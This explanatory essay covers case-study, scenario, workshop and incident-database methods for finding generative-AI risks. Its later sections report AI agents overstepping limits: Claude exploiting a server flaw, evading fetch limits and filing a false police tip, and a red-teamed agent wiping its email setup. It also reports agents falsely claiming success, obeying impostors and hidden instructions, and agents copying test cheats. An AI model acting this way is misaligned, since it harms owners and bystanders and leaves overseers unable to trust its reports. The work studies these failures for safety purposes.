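# Case-Study, Scenario and Workshop Methods for Identifying Risks of Generative AI

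## What risk identification is and which methods it uses

Risk identification means finding and describing what could go wrong with a system, before estimating how likely or severe it would be. A generative AI system includes a model that produces text, images, code or actions, and the tools, interface, users and organisation around it. Risk identification covers all of these parts because problems can start in any of them.

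A companion chatbot is a useful example for risk identification because it may do damage even when it works exactly as its makers intended. The app uses a language model to play a friend or partner, stores what its users tell it and answers at any hour. Many of its users are lonely adults, and a good number are teenagers.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is actual damage, such as a teenager's depression after months of talking only to a chatbot. A hazard is a state that can lead to harm. A chatbot that agrees with whatever a distressed user writes is a hazard, and it can remain one for a long time without anyone being harmed. A risk is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity.

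*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions of risk from standards bodies. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. If a user of the chatbot grows so attached that she never cancels her subscription, her attachment is an opportunity under the first definition when the objective is revenue, but something to investigate under the second. Ziosi and colleagues prioritize the safety definition, which is the one that fits the harms in this field.

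### Identification and assessment

Risk management usually has five stages, which Ziosi and colleagues list as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The New South Wales Government's *Risk Management Process*, a guide for public agencies, frames the middle three as questions. In identification, an agency answers "What can happen and why?" In analysis, it considers how likely the event is, what would follow from it and whether existing safeguards would work. In evaluation, it decides whether it can accept the result.

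Sources use the word "assessment" differently, which causes some confusion. ISO (2018) uses it for identification, analysis and evaluation together. AI researchers often use it more narrowly. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026), for example, treats identification as uncovering potential harms and assessment as quantifying them. The narrower usage is more convenient because it separates finding risks from measuring them.

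As Zhou and colleagues point out, all later analysis depends on the first pool of risks. An analyst takes a risk from the list of identified risks and estimates its likelihood and severity, and a manager then compares the estimate with a threshold. A risk that nobody wrote down gets no score, and a reader of the finished table cannot see that it is missing.

Testing has the same weakness. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes directed evaluation as selecting a target, such as a particular risk of harm, turning it into something observable and measuring it. This process therefore does not test for failures that nobody anticipated. Suppose the chatbot's makers list privacy leaks, sexual content and bad medical advice as risks, and the app passes tests for all three. If the app also displaces some users' friendships, repeating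 those tests will not show it.

A risk that is missed at first can still be added to the list later. ISO describes risk management as iterative, and Weidinger and colleagues also allow for exploratory evaluation, an open-ended probing of a system that can raise questions nobody had thought to ask. But someone still has to identify the missed risk, and after release the first person to notice it may be someone it has harmed. It is also hard to calculate a method's coverage, the share of the relevant risks that it captures, because nobody has a complete list.

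### Why generative systems make it harder

Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI-specific risk management standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow AI, meaning systems with one job. A safety team can name the users, the setting and the right answer for a program that screens chest X-rays, but may be able to name none of them for a generative system. Weidinger and colleagues observe that developers of general-purpose systems often do not yet know the applications or the user base, and so do not know in which contexts to test for safety. Even when a system has a stated purpose, as a companion chatbot does, people might use it for something else, such as rehearsing a job interview, asking about their medication, or having it imitate a dead parent. For early testing, Weidinger and colleagues recommend inventing likely applications and walking through the steps a user would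 take in each, but they add that this cannot replace studying actual use.

Many of the people at risk never use the system. Weidinger and colleagues mention an AI-generated image that led news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, after which the US stock market briefly fell. The investors who lost money may never have used an image generator. Other people at risk include workers who label disturbing outputs and residents of towns that share their water with a data centre. A chatbot can also affect a user's spouse, a younger brother who borrows the phone, and a classmate whose secrets the user types in. ISO (2018) already counts anyone whom an activity can affect as a stakeholder, but these people are easy to overlook because they do not open accounts or file support tickets. A risk that spreads beyond direct users to institutions or society is usually called systemic risk, though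 the EU's AI Act gives the term a narrower legal meaning.

Some effects appear only after long use. Weidinger and colleagues cite a hypothesis, relevant to companion apps, that the sense of isolation from too much technology may show up only after frequent exposure, and between sessions. If so, even reading every transcript might not reveal the harm. Other effects are too small to detect in any one person and can be seen only across a population, which is one reason these researchers examine systemic impact separately from a model's capabilities and from human interaction with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Evidence about risks emerges slowly while the systems improve quickly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and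 those who wait may leave people exposed.

### The case study and how researchers choose cases

A case study is a close examination of one event, system or organisation in its context, or a comparison of a few. In *Building Theories from Case Study Research*, a guide from management research, Eisenhardt (1989) describes its purpose as understanding the dynamics within single settings. Researchers usually combine several kinds of evidence, such as archives, interviews, questionnaires and observation, and some of it can be numerical. For the chatbot, a researcher might follow one widower for six months, reading his chats with his permission and talking to his daughter, or study four users this way and compare them.

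Random selection is seldom the best way to choose cases. Eisenhardt recommends theoretical sampling, in which researchers pick cases that are likely to repeat or extend an emerging explanation. One design compares polar types, such as two users of similar age, income and hours on the app, one doing well and the other badly. *What is the Eisenhardt Method, really?* (Eisenhardt, 2021) also describes matched pairs, where the researcher finds two cases with the same starting conditions and traces how they develop.

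*Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) argues that extreme cases usually reveal more than typical ones, because they involve more people and more of the underlying mechanisms. It also describes the critical case, which a researcher chooses so that the result will apply to other cases. For example, an occupational clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. It looked for a single workplace that followed every safety rule, instead of sampling local firms, reasoning that damage found there would probably exist at less careful firms too.

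The same reasoning applies to the chatbot. A researcher who suspects that companion apps displace human company could choose an app that enforces a daily time limit and study the users with the least reason to withdraw, such as married people who have jobs and play football every week. If even they see less of their friends, lonelier users without a time limit probably do too. If they don't, companion apps may still have that effect on other users.

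All this assumes that the researcher has judged the case correctly, and Flyvbjerg admits to having once misjudged one. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg for a study of power and planning, believing that rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else, so that if it gave way to power in Aalborg, it would do so everywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the study, Flyvbjerg learned that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also far stronger than its counterparts in other cities, so the inference no longer held. Outsiders know much less about the users of a commercial chatbot than Flyvbjerg knew about Danish cities, so the mistake must be easy to repeat.

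Flyvbjerg's third type is the paradigmatic case, which shows the general character of a class and becomes a reference point for later work. There is no rule for recognising one in advance.

### Generalising to an explanation or to a population

Whether a single case can support conclusions about others, which people often dispute, depends on the kind of conclusion. Generalising to a population means saying how common something is, for example that one teenage user in twenty becomes dependent on an app. This requires statistical sampling, in which researchers draw people at random from the population so that the proportions in the sample match those outside it.

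Researchers can instead generalise to an explanation, which the methodologist Robert Yin calls analytic generalisation. In an extract on BetterEvaluation's *Encyclopedia of Case Study Research* page, he divides it into two steps. Investigators first show how their findings bear on a theory or a theoretical sequence of events, then use that theory to identify other situations where similar events might occur. Suppose a case study of the chatbot finds that a user reports a quarrel, the app takes the user's side, and after enough repetitions the user stops making up with friends. That sequence gives researchers a reason to look at an agreeable coaching app and hardly any reason to look at a translation tool. Yin adds that the argument is stronger when researchers collect evidence for rival explanations (perhaps the friends had moved away) and when more than one case supports it. In Eisenhardt's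 account, each case is a separate test of whether the pattern holds, so adding cases does not turn the study into a survey.

One well-documented case shows that a harm can happen and how, which is mostly enough to identify it as a risk. It cannot show how likely the harm is. Researchers choose cases in which something happened, so a count of their cases would mislead. Flyvbjerg, who defends the case-study method, agrees that large samples are essential for learning how widespread something is. A single case can also disprove a general claim, such as "Our age check keeps children out," if it documents one twelve-year-old getting past the check.

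A reader might suspect that case researchers simply find what they expected. Flyvbjerg replies that those who do in-depth studies typically report that the material forced them to abandon their first ideas. These researchers have a stake in the method, so their testimony probably settles less than Flyvbjerg thinks.

### Hazard analysis, scenarios, workshops and taxonomies

A hazard analysis begins with one system and traces how it could cause harm. Early safety engineers checked components one at a time. Weidinger and colleagues explain that this works poorly when software and people interact freely, because harm can result from the interaction.

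A scenario is a plausible account of how a use of AI could unfold. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, describe it as a possible future situation that traces back to current events, trends and policies. It has to be plausible and internally consistent, but it is not a claim about what will happen and can be useful even if events turn out differently. Some people use the term more broadly. One typology that Barnett and colleagues cite includes predictive scenarios (what will happen), explorative scenarios (what can happen) and normative scenarios (how to reach a target). Risk identification mainly uses explorative scenarios. Every scenario also leaves things out, and Barnett and colleagues quote the view that scenarios are "always selective and political". For example, the chatbot's marketing department would write a different scenario than a school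 nurse would.

In a workshop, people with different knowledge of a system meet to work through its possible consequences, usually with a facilitator. Organisations used workshops to find risks long before generative AI, and the New South Wales guide suggests them for any public agency. Workshops take time, and some participants talk far more than others. Zhou and colleagues add that groups starting from scratch tend to focus on familiar worries such as privacy, and that many organisations cannot assemble a representative group.

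Case studies, hazard analyses, scenarios and workshops can be called "case-based methods" because they all start from a concrete use or event. A risk taxonomy, by contrast, is a structured list of defined risk categories that the user checks to see which apply. Zhou and colleagues credit taxonomies with a shared vocabulary but call them largely retrospective, since they organise known risks. That is somewhat harsh, because the taxonomy of Weidinger and colleagues also includes risks that they anticipate from foreseeable capabilities, although someone still had to think of those risks before they could be listed.

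Only the case study has to wait for something to happen; a team can begin on the others while the app is still a plan. For the companion chatbot, they lead to questions like these:

| Method | Question about the companion chatbot |
|---|---|
| Case study | What happened between this user and the app, in what order, and what in the app and in the user's life made it possible? |
| Hazard analysis | Which combinations of model behaviour, app design and a user's state of mind could lead to harm, and which safeguards would have to fail? |
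| Scenario | If half of a school class had such a companion, what might their friendships look like two years later? |
| Workshop | What do teenagers, parents, therapists and developers each expect to go wrong, and what occurs to them once they have heard one another? |
| Taxonomy | Which categories on the list, from privacy to loss of autonomy, apply to this app? |

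## Learning from reported incidents

Developers can learn about risks before their own products hurt someone by studying public databases, which hold hundreds of cases in which a generative AI system caused harm or nearly did. Two of them, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, take submissions from people, and reviewers check each one by hand. A third, the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gathers its entries automatically.

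A database entry usually rests on press coverage, so it has far less detail than a full case study. But a researcher who describes several hundred entries in the same terms can see which failures recur and who suffers from them. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) did this with 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. Earlier studies of such entries had a narrower focus. Raji and colleagues reviewed 283 incidents to classify engineering failures, and Lee and colleagues reviewed 321 to classify privacy risks.

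### From database entries to a coded dataset

The first step is to collect entries and remove duplicates. Li and colleagues combined AIID and AIAAIC but left out the OECD monitor because it is curated by software and uses a broader definition of an incident. The same deepfake can appear in two databases under different headlines, so researchers have to match entries by event and count each event once.

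Researchers then have to decide what counts as generative AI, since the databases cover every kind of AI system. Li and colleagues went through the combined list by hand and kept the incidents where the fault lay with a system that produces new text, images, audio or video. Deciding which system was at fault takes some judgement. If a recommendation algorithm spreads a faked video to millions of people, a researcher could blame the algorithm, the video generator or both.

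Next comes coding, which means giving each incident labels from a codebook, a list of categories with definitions. Li and colleagues recorded four things about each incident:

- the type of output (text, image, audio, video or a mixture)
- up to two groups of people who suffered harm
- up to two kinds of harm
- every "sociotechnical failure mode" that contributed, meaning a way in which the system, its makers, its users or the institutions around it brought about the harm

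The researchers based their list of harms on existing taxonomies, including that of Weidinger and colleagues, and their list of failures on Raji's. They revised both lists as they read. For example, Raji's list covered only engineering failures, but many of the incidents came from what users did, so they added failure modes that arise from use.

Two coding rules affect the results. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had come to harm, the coders assumed the worst case. For example, one chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong. When an incident involved more than two harms, they kept only the two most severe, judging severity partly by the size of the group affected.

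The last step is to check that the labels do not depend on who assigns them. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the coders' actual agreement, p_o, with the agreement they would reach by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two coders each label 40 of 100 incidents as malicious and agree on 90 of the 100. Coders who assigned labels at random at the same rate would agree on about 52, since 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.79, which most researchers would accept.

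Li and colleagues relied on consensus to code the incidents. Two of them practised together on a random 10%, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to settle every disagreement. The agreed answers don't show which categories the two found hard to apply.

### A worked example

In 2023 a lawyer in Colorado filed a motion citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, without checking that the cases existed.

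The output is text and the lawyer is the end user. The client, whose motion has no support, is what Li and colleagues call an individual beyond the end user. The court also lost time and the lawyer's reputation suffered, so a coder has more candidates than the two places allow. Li and colleagues classify the harm from such court filings under human rights and civil liberties, presumably because the filings threaten a fair hearing.

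Li and colleagues argue that a case like that of the lawyer who relied on nonexistent cases from ChatGPT requires two failure modes. The first is hallucination, in which a system presents false statements as facts. The second is improper use, in which someone uses a system for work that requires a professional licence or has to meet industry standards, and does not properly review the output. The incident would not have happened if ChatGPT had found real cases or if the lawyer had looked them up. Either the AI company or the bar association could therefore intervene to prevent similar incidents.

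A third label is arguable. Li and colleagues mention a Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce and said she had not realised that ChatGPT could make things up. A coder who believed a similar excuse in the Colorado case might add "lack of transparency about capabilities or limitations" and put part of the blame on the developer. Li and colleagues used that label for only three of their 499 incidents.

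### What the 499 incidents contained

Of the 499 incidents, 219 involved text systems, 93 image generators, 76 video systems, 49 audio systems, and 62 systems with several kinds of output. Li and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 modes according to the stage at which each arose. An incident can have several failure modes, so the counts for the modes add up to more than 499.

| Stage | Incidents | Failure modes |
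|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor-quality training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), lack of robustness against adversarial prompting (19), failure of safety guardrails (13), failure of commonsense reasoning (2) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about capabilities or limitations (3) |
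| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

About 60% of the incidents involved a failure in how someone used the system, and about 40% involved deliberate misuse. Much of the misuse involved deepfakes. Criminals imitated company executives to steal money, and others made people appear to say offensive things they had never said. Some made pornographic images of real people without their knowledge. The "nudification" tools that Li and colleagues could identify were built on open-source models such as Stable Diffusion.

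Undisclosed or unwelcome use covers cases where people expected human work but got AI output, such as when students cheat or publishers replace an illustrator. Contested use covers cases where nobody can tell whether AI was involved and someone may be falsely accused.

The resulting taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories. The most common category was autonomy, which includes impersonation and identity theft. Only one harm was new to the literature that Li and colleagues had reviewed. They call it "overburdening ecosystems", which happens when AI-generated material floods a space meant for human work. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-generated stories that their editors closed the online submission portals. Since 499 incidents produced only one new harm, reading incidents seems to be better at showing how known harms come about than at finding unknown ones, although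 a team that starts with a codebook built from earlier taxonomies will also tend to find the harms already in it.

Most of the incidents hurt people who had not used the system. Autonomy harms fell on outsiders in all but one case, and political and economic harms fell on society in all but one. Only reputational harms tended to affect users and developers. Hallucination was the most frequent cause of harm to users and developers, while outsiders suffered mainly from malicious or undisclosed use. Li and colleagues conclude that testing a model's capabilities mostly protects its users, and that protecting everyone else requires studying how people use the model.

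They also argue that generative AI weakens accountability. People who choose to use a risky product normally bear some of the risk, so they have a reason to be careful. The argument is that with generative AI, users get most of the benefits and outsiders most of the harm, and an outsider's main remedy may be a slow lawsuit. The incidents support the claim about harm but contain no information about benefits, and many people who never use a chatbot may benefit from one that their doctor uses.

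An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, the vast majority hurt the person using the system, and most were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself, citing research by Hutiri and colleagues on speech generators, where most harms also fell on people other than the user. This is plausible, since cloned voices are usually meant to fool somebody else. But Velázquez and colleagues classified incidents with language models, whereas Li and colleagues coded by hand and, in complicated cases, favoured harms to larger groups. These choices could explain some of the gap, and coding both sets of incidents with one codebook would show how much.

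### What the databases leave out

Li and colleagues warn that their dataset probably does not represent the true range or frequency of harms. The number of incidents of one type in a database depends on how many occurred and what share were reported, and nobody knows those shares. For example, if one in ten deepfake frauds reached a database but only one in a thousand concealed uses of a chatbot at work did, equal numbers of entries would mean that the concealed uses were a hundred times as common.

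Li and colleagues expect incidents such as faked celebrity videos to be overreported, because they make good news stories and readers understand them at once. They expect poor data cleaning and weak safeguards to be underreported, partly because companies have no incentive or obligation to publish what they find in testing. People who break their school's or employer's rules by using AI also have reason to hide it. So although malicious use accounts for 40% of the incidents in the databases, its share of all harms could be much lower.

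The databases also don't record how often people used each kind of system. Text systems caused more than four times as many of the incidents as audio systems. But if people used text systems a hundred times as often, audio systems would have caused about 22 times as many incidents per use, and a regulator who went by the raw counts would wrongly look at text systems first.

Slow harms hardly appear in either database, because both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition adds that it is "sudden". A companion chatbot that gradually replaces a teenager's friends produces no such event unless it leads to a crisis. Li and colleagues deliberately avoided guessing at long-term effects when they coded, and they note that addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking may fall mainly on users. The finding about outsiders therefore comes from a source that is likely to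 miss some of the worst harms to users.

What ordinary people notice matters too, because a problem that nobody recognises will not lead to a complaint or a news story. In April 2026, several of the same researchers published a survey on this, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2026). They wrote 24 short scenarios based on reported incidents and on 12 of their 14 failure modes. They left out resource demands, which rarely show up in a single conversation, and lack of robustness against adversarial prompting, which overlapped with other modes. Most of the scenarios involve a fictional chatbot called Waso, so that opinions about ChatGPT would not affect the answers. In one, the reader is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for recipes.

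The researchers recruited 960 people in the United States through Prolific, an online panel, and randomly assigned them scenarios. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as hallucination, but often unaware of failures that begin with a developer's design and release decisions, such as how it collects data. Yet problematic data collection was the second most common failure mode in the incident study, with 86 cases. Many of those cases involved developers scraping the internet, and some led to lawsuits, so lawyers and reporters probably brought them to light. A database that relied on user complaints might contain very few such cases.

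The participants named a wide range of risks when given a concrete situation, whereas earlier research had suggested that most people know only a few. Many thought that users and the public should help deal with the risks, as well as governments and companies.

The survey also provided some incidental evidence about coding. After eight specialists in responsible AI checked which failure each scenario illustrated, the researchers moved two of the 24 scenarios to a different failure mode and noted further plausible modes for four others. The researchers had written each scenario to illustrate a particular failure, and a quarter still needed a correction or an addition, so real incidents known only from press reports must be harder to code.

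### The false tip in Philadelphia

Incident counts do not show what happened inside a company before an incident became public. To learn that, a researcher needs a detailed account of one case. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is unusually detailed. It describes four groups of actions that Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

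Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the forms it filled in was a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, type in personal data or send anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

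Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. That seems a poor description of the false tip, because the relevant restriction was missing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. A table of results would group the two incidents together, but they call for different remedies. Better instructions might have prevented the false tip, while preventing the form submissions requires getting a model to follow the instructions it has.

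The dates matter most for governance. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, told the police on 7 October, and published its report on 9 October. The police, who had not noticed the tip, searched their records and found it marked as spam. It had never reached homicide investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

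Governments often respond to such delays by setting a deadline for notification. Here a deadline that started when the company discovered the problem could have shortened the delay by nine days at most, because the other 72 passed before anyone knew about the problem. Сизов (2026) notes in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, that the incidents came to light in a review of model activity that began in July, and reasonably takes this as a sign that the company knew too little about what its models were doing in real time. A rule that required live monitoring of agents on the open internet, or an alert whenever one submits a form, would have addressed the 72 days before discovery. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents.

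The police could not have reported this as an AI incident, because the tip read like something a person might write and a police department has no reason to suspect that an AI company is testing on its website. Until October, the only evidence was in Anthropic's logs and a spam folder, so a journalist could not have found the story and no public database could have listed it.

The account still comes mostly from Anthropic, the company whose conduct is in question. Anthropic says that the cases it has identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and rates them as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. It also says that it briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved. It withholds the affected organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders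 therefore cannot check most of the claim about impact. The Philadelphia case is an exception because the police have confirmed what happened to the tip, though ABC News reports that officials did not explain why it went to spam. If it had not gone to spam, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist.

The case also fits poorly into the categories that Li and colleagues drew from their 499 incidents. Hallucination covers the invented sighting, but no failure mode covers the model sending it. This is because the taxonomy describes systems that produce content for people, and here the model acted by itself. Researchers have since extended the taxonomy to AI agents in the workplace.

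## Case studies of AI systems observed in use

An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and made public. Researchers can instead create their own cases by letting people use a system in realistic conditions and recording what happens. Since they keep the logs, they can reconstruct failures that nobody would have reported. But they choose the system, the people and the conditions, and these choices affect what goes wrong.

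### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied six AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions over many steps. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine and could execute shell commands there. It also had an email account, access to the chat platform Discord, and a memory that lasted between conversations. The researchers did not restrict these tools, and they let the agents edit any of their files, including their operating instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

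Each agent had an owner, who set it up and had authority over it. Anyone else who wrote to it was a non-owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers, working without a fixed script, chatted with the agents, emailed them and tried to break them (red-teaming). Shapira and colleagues looked for failures that appear when a model has tools, memory and several people giving it instructions, rather than weaknesses that any chatbot has, such as hallucination on its own.

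| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | An agent disabled its own email setup to protect a secret, but the message stayed on the server |
| 2 | Agents ran commands and handed over email records for people who did not own them |
| 3 | An agent refused to give out a Social Security number, then sent the whole email that contained it |
| 4 | Two agents kept answering each other for at least nine days |
| 5 | A non-owner overloaded the owner's email server |
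| 6 | A model provider's service cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects and gave only "unknown error" as the reason |
| 7 | A researcher used an agent's real mistake to get larger and larger concessions from it |
| 8 | An agent accepted an impostor as its owner |
| 9 | One agent taught another how to download research papers |
| 10 | An agent adopted rules that an outsider could rewrite, and removed people from the Discord server |
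| 11 | An agent emailed a false accusation against a named person to all its contacts |
| 12 | An agent refused to pass malicious instructions to other agents |
| 13 | An agent refused to forge the sender of an email |
| 14 | An agent refused to alter stored emails |
| 15 | Two agents rejected a false claim that someone had taken over their owner's accounts |
| 16 | One agent warned another about a researcher's suspicious requests |

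The first eleven cases are the main case studies. Case 9 was a success, although people often describe all eleven as failures. The researchers ran case 11 after the two weeks had ended. In the last five cases the agents did not give in, though two of these are doubtful. In case 15, the agents checked the story by messaging their owner's Discord account, which was one of the accounts the impostor had said were stolen. In case 16, the second agent had already done what the researcher asked before the warning came.

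Case 1 began when a non-owner emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting emails. She kept pressing, and Ash offered to reset its email account, asked her to confirm, and wiped the email setup on its own machine. Ash's owner had to reinstall everything by hand. Ash claimed that the secret was gone, but the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The next day Ash published a post that presented the reset as a success.

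Ash would have passed an evaluation that checked only whether it revealed the password. The damage was to the email setup, which the researchers had not set out to test. Ash announced the reset but falsely claimed to have deleted the secret. The researchers learned this because the owner checked the mailbox instead of relying on the agent's report. Shapira and colleagues found similar false reports in other cases and consider them a distinctive risk of agents, since people and other agents may base later decisions on them.

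Case 4 began when an owner shut down one of two agents, mistakenly thinking they were stuck in an endless conversation. A user had in fact been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. On the fourth attempt, two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the text of a short novel, at very little cost. More worryingly, agents given routine requests started background tasks with no end condition and reported success, so a brief question could leave a permanent process running on the owner's server.

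In case 7, Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them objected and rejected every remedy as too small. Ash deleted the names from its memory files and eventually agreed to leave the server. It stopped answering other users until its owner told it to stay. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training a model to respond helpfully to distress makes this kind of exploitation possible.

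The conditions were only partly realistic. Strangers will try to manipulate any agent with a public email address, but most of them will not be AI researchers. The software was at an early stage, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people prompted most of the agents' actions. A company that gave its agents fewer permissions would avoid some of the failures observed.

For this reason, Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could fix from those that may need a different design. Giving Ash a tool for deleting emails would be easy. Stopping an agent from following instructions hidden in a document is much harder, because a language model receives both its instructions and the documents it processes as the same stream of text. Failures with that cause are more likely to occur in other agents.

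### What one counterexample proves

Shapira and colleagues argue that a single concrete counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, whereas showing that it is robust takes extensive evidence. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail. One case can disprove a claim such as "the agent obeys only its owner", but an owner also needs to know how often to expect such a failure.

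A short calculation shows how little one failure says about that. Suppose researchers run 20 independent trials under the same conditions and see one failure, a rate of 5%. The exact 95% confidence interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, has two limits. At the lower one, a result of one or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. At the upper one, a result of one failure or none would occur only 2.5% of the time:

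1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.0013

(1 − p)^20 + 20p(1 − p)^19 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.249

The true rate could therefore be from about 0.1% to 25%. An owner who gave the agent 100 such tasks a month might see anywhere from one failure every eight months to 25 a month.

*Agents of Chaos* does not allow even this calculation. Its twenty researchers cannot be counted as twenty trials, because each could try many things, learn from the others and continue until something broke, and the agents remembered earlier conversations. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Shapira and colleagues did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can divide the failures by the number of attempts. Other researchers have since built a taxonomy from the eleven main cases, since a taxonomy requires only that the failures happened.

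Refusals are just as hard to interpret. In case 12, the agent refused more than 14 variations of one approach. If those had been 14 independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be 23%. It would take 368 refusals in a row to bring the limit below 1%.

For deliberate attacks, though, a rare failure may be almost as bad as a common one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An owner who learns that an impostor can take control of an agent should fix the problem without waiting to find out how often it happens. The rate matters more for accidents such as the endless background tasks, because nobody is trying to cause them and the owner has to weigh them against the agent's usefulness.

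### From observation to experiment

In several of these cases, behaviour passed from one agent to another. Without being asked, Ash shared with another agent the rules that the outsider could rewrite. The warning in case 16 made the second agent more cautious. The researchers could record these exchanges but could not tell how often such exchanges happen or what makes them more likely.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured whether cheating spreads among agents that see one another's work. It did not replicate *Agents of Chaos*, since it used different models, its agents wrote code instead of handling email, and no outsider tried to manipulate them. It is closer to a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which agents in a research team reported a cheat to the group but could not stop it spreading, and Vaid's experiments suggest a reason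 why they could not.

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and main analysis of each before it began. They included 20,111 agents, where each session with a model is one agent and is counted again in each new round. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

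When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions did not include it.

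Later in the team experiment, 94% of agents cheated if their record contained a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. That comparison alone could be misleading because some problems may be easier to cheat on, so two teammates might both cheat without either influencing the other. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record and changed one feature at a time, which is usually impossible in a case study. For the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheating rose from 44% with no accepted cheat in the record to 96% with one. For an older model, gpt-4.1, it rose from 9% to 86%.

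Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record included a line about an audit reversing the cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied it, compared with 96% without that line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. This may be because agents can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat.

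The timing of warnings mattered. After an honest agent sent a warning, the cheating rate was 20% when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% when it showed that the cheat had been accepted. The agents that Paglieri and colleagues observed may have given their warnings too late. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

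To test larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Over three rounds, the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Yet when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Because the agents influenced one another, these results give much less information than the same number of independent trials would. Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to show whether the shape of the network mattered.

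The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. If the cases were independent, this would put its cheating rate below about 4%. Testing only that model might have led someone to conclude that cheating does not spread. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so the result for Opus 5.5 does not show that the same company's other models are immune.

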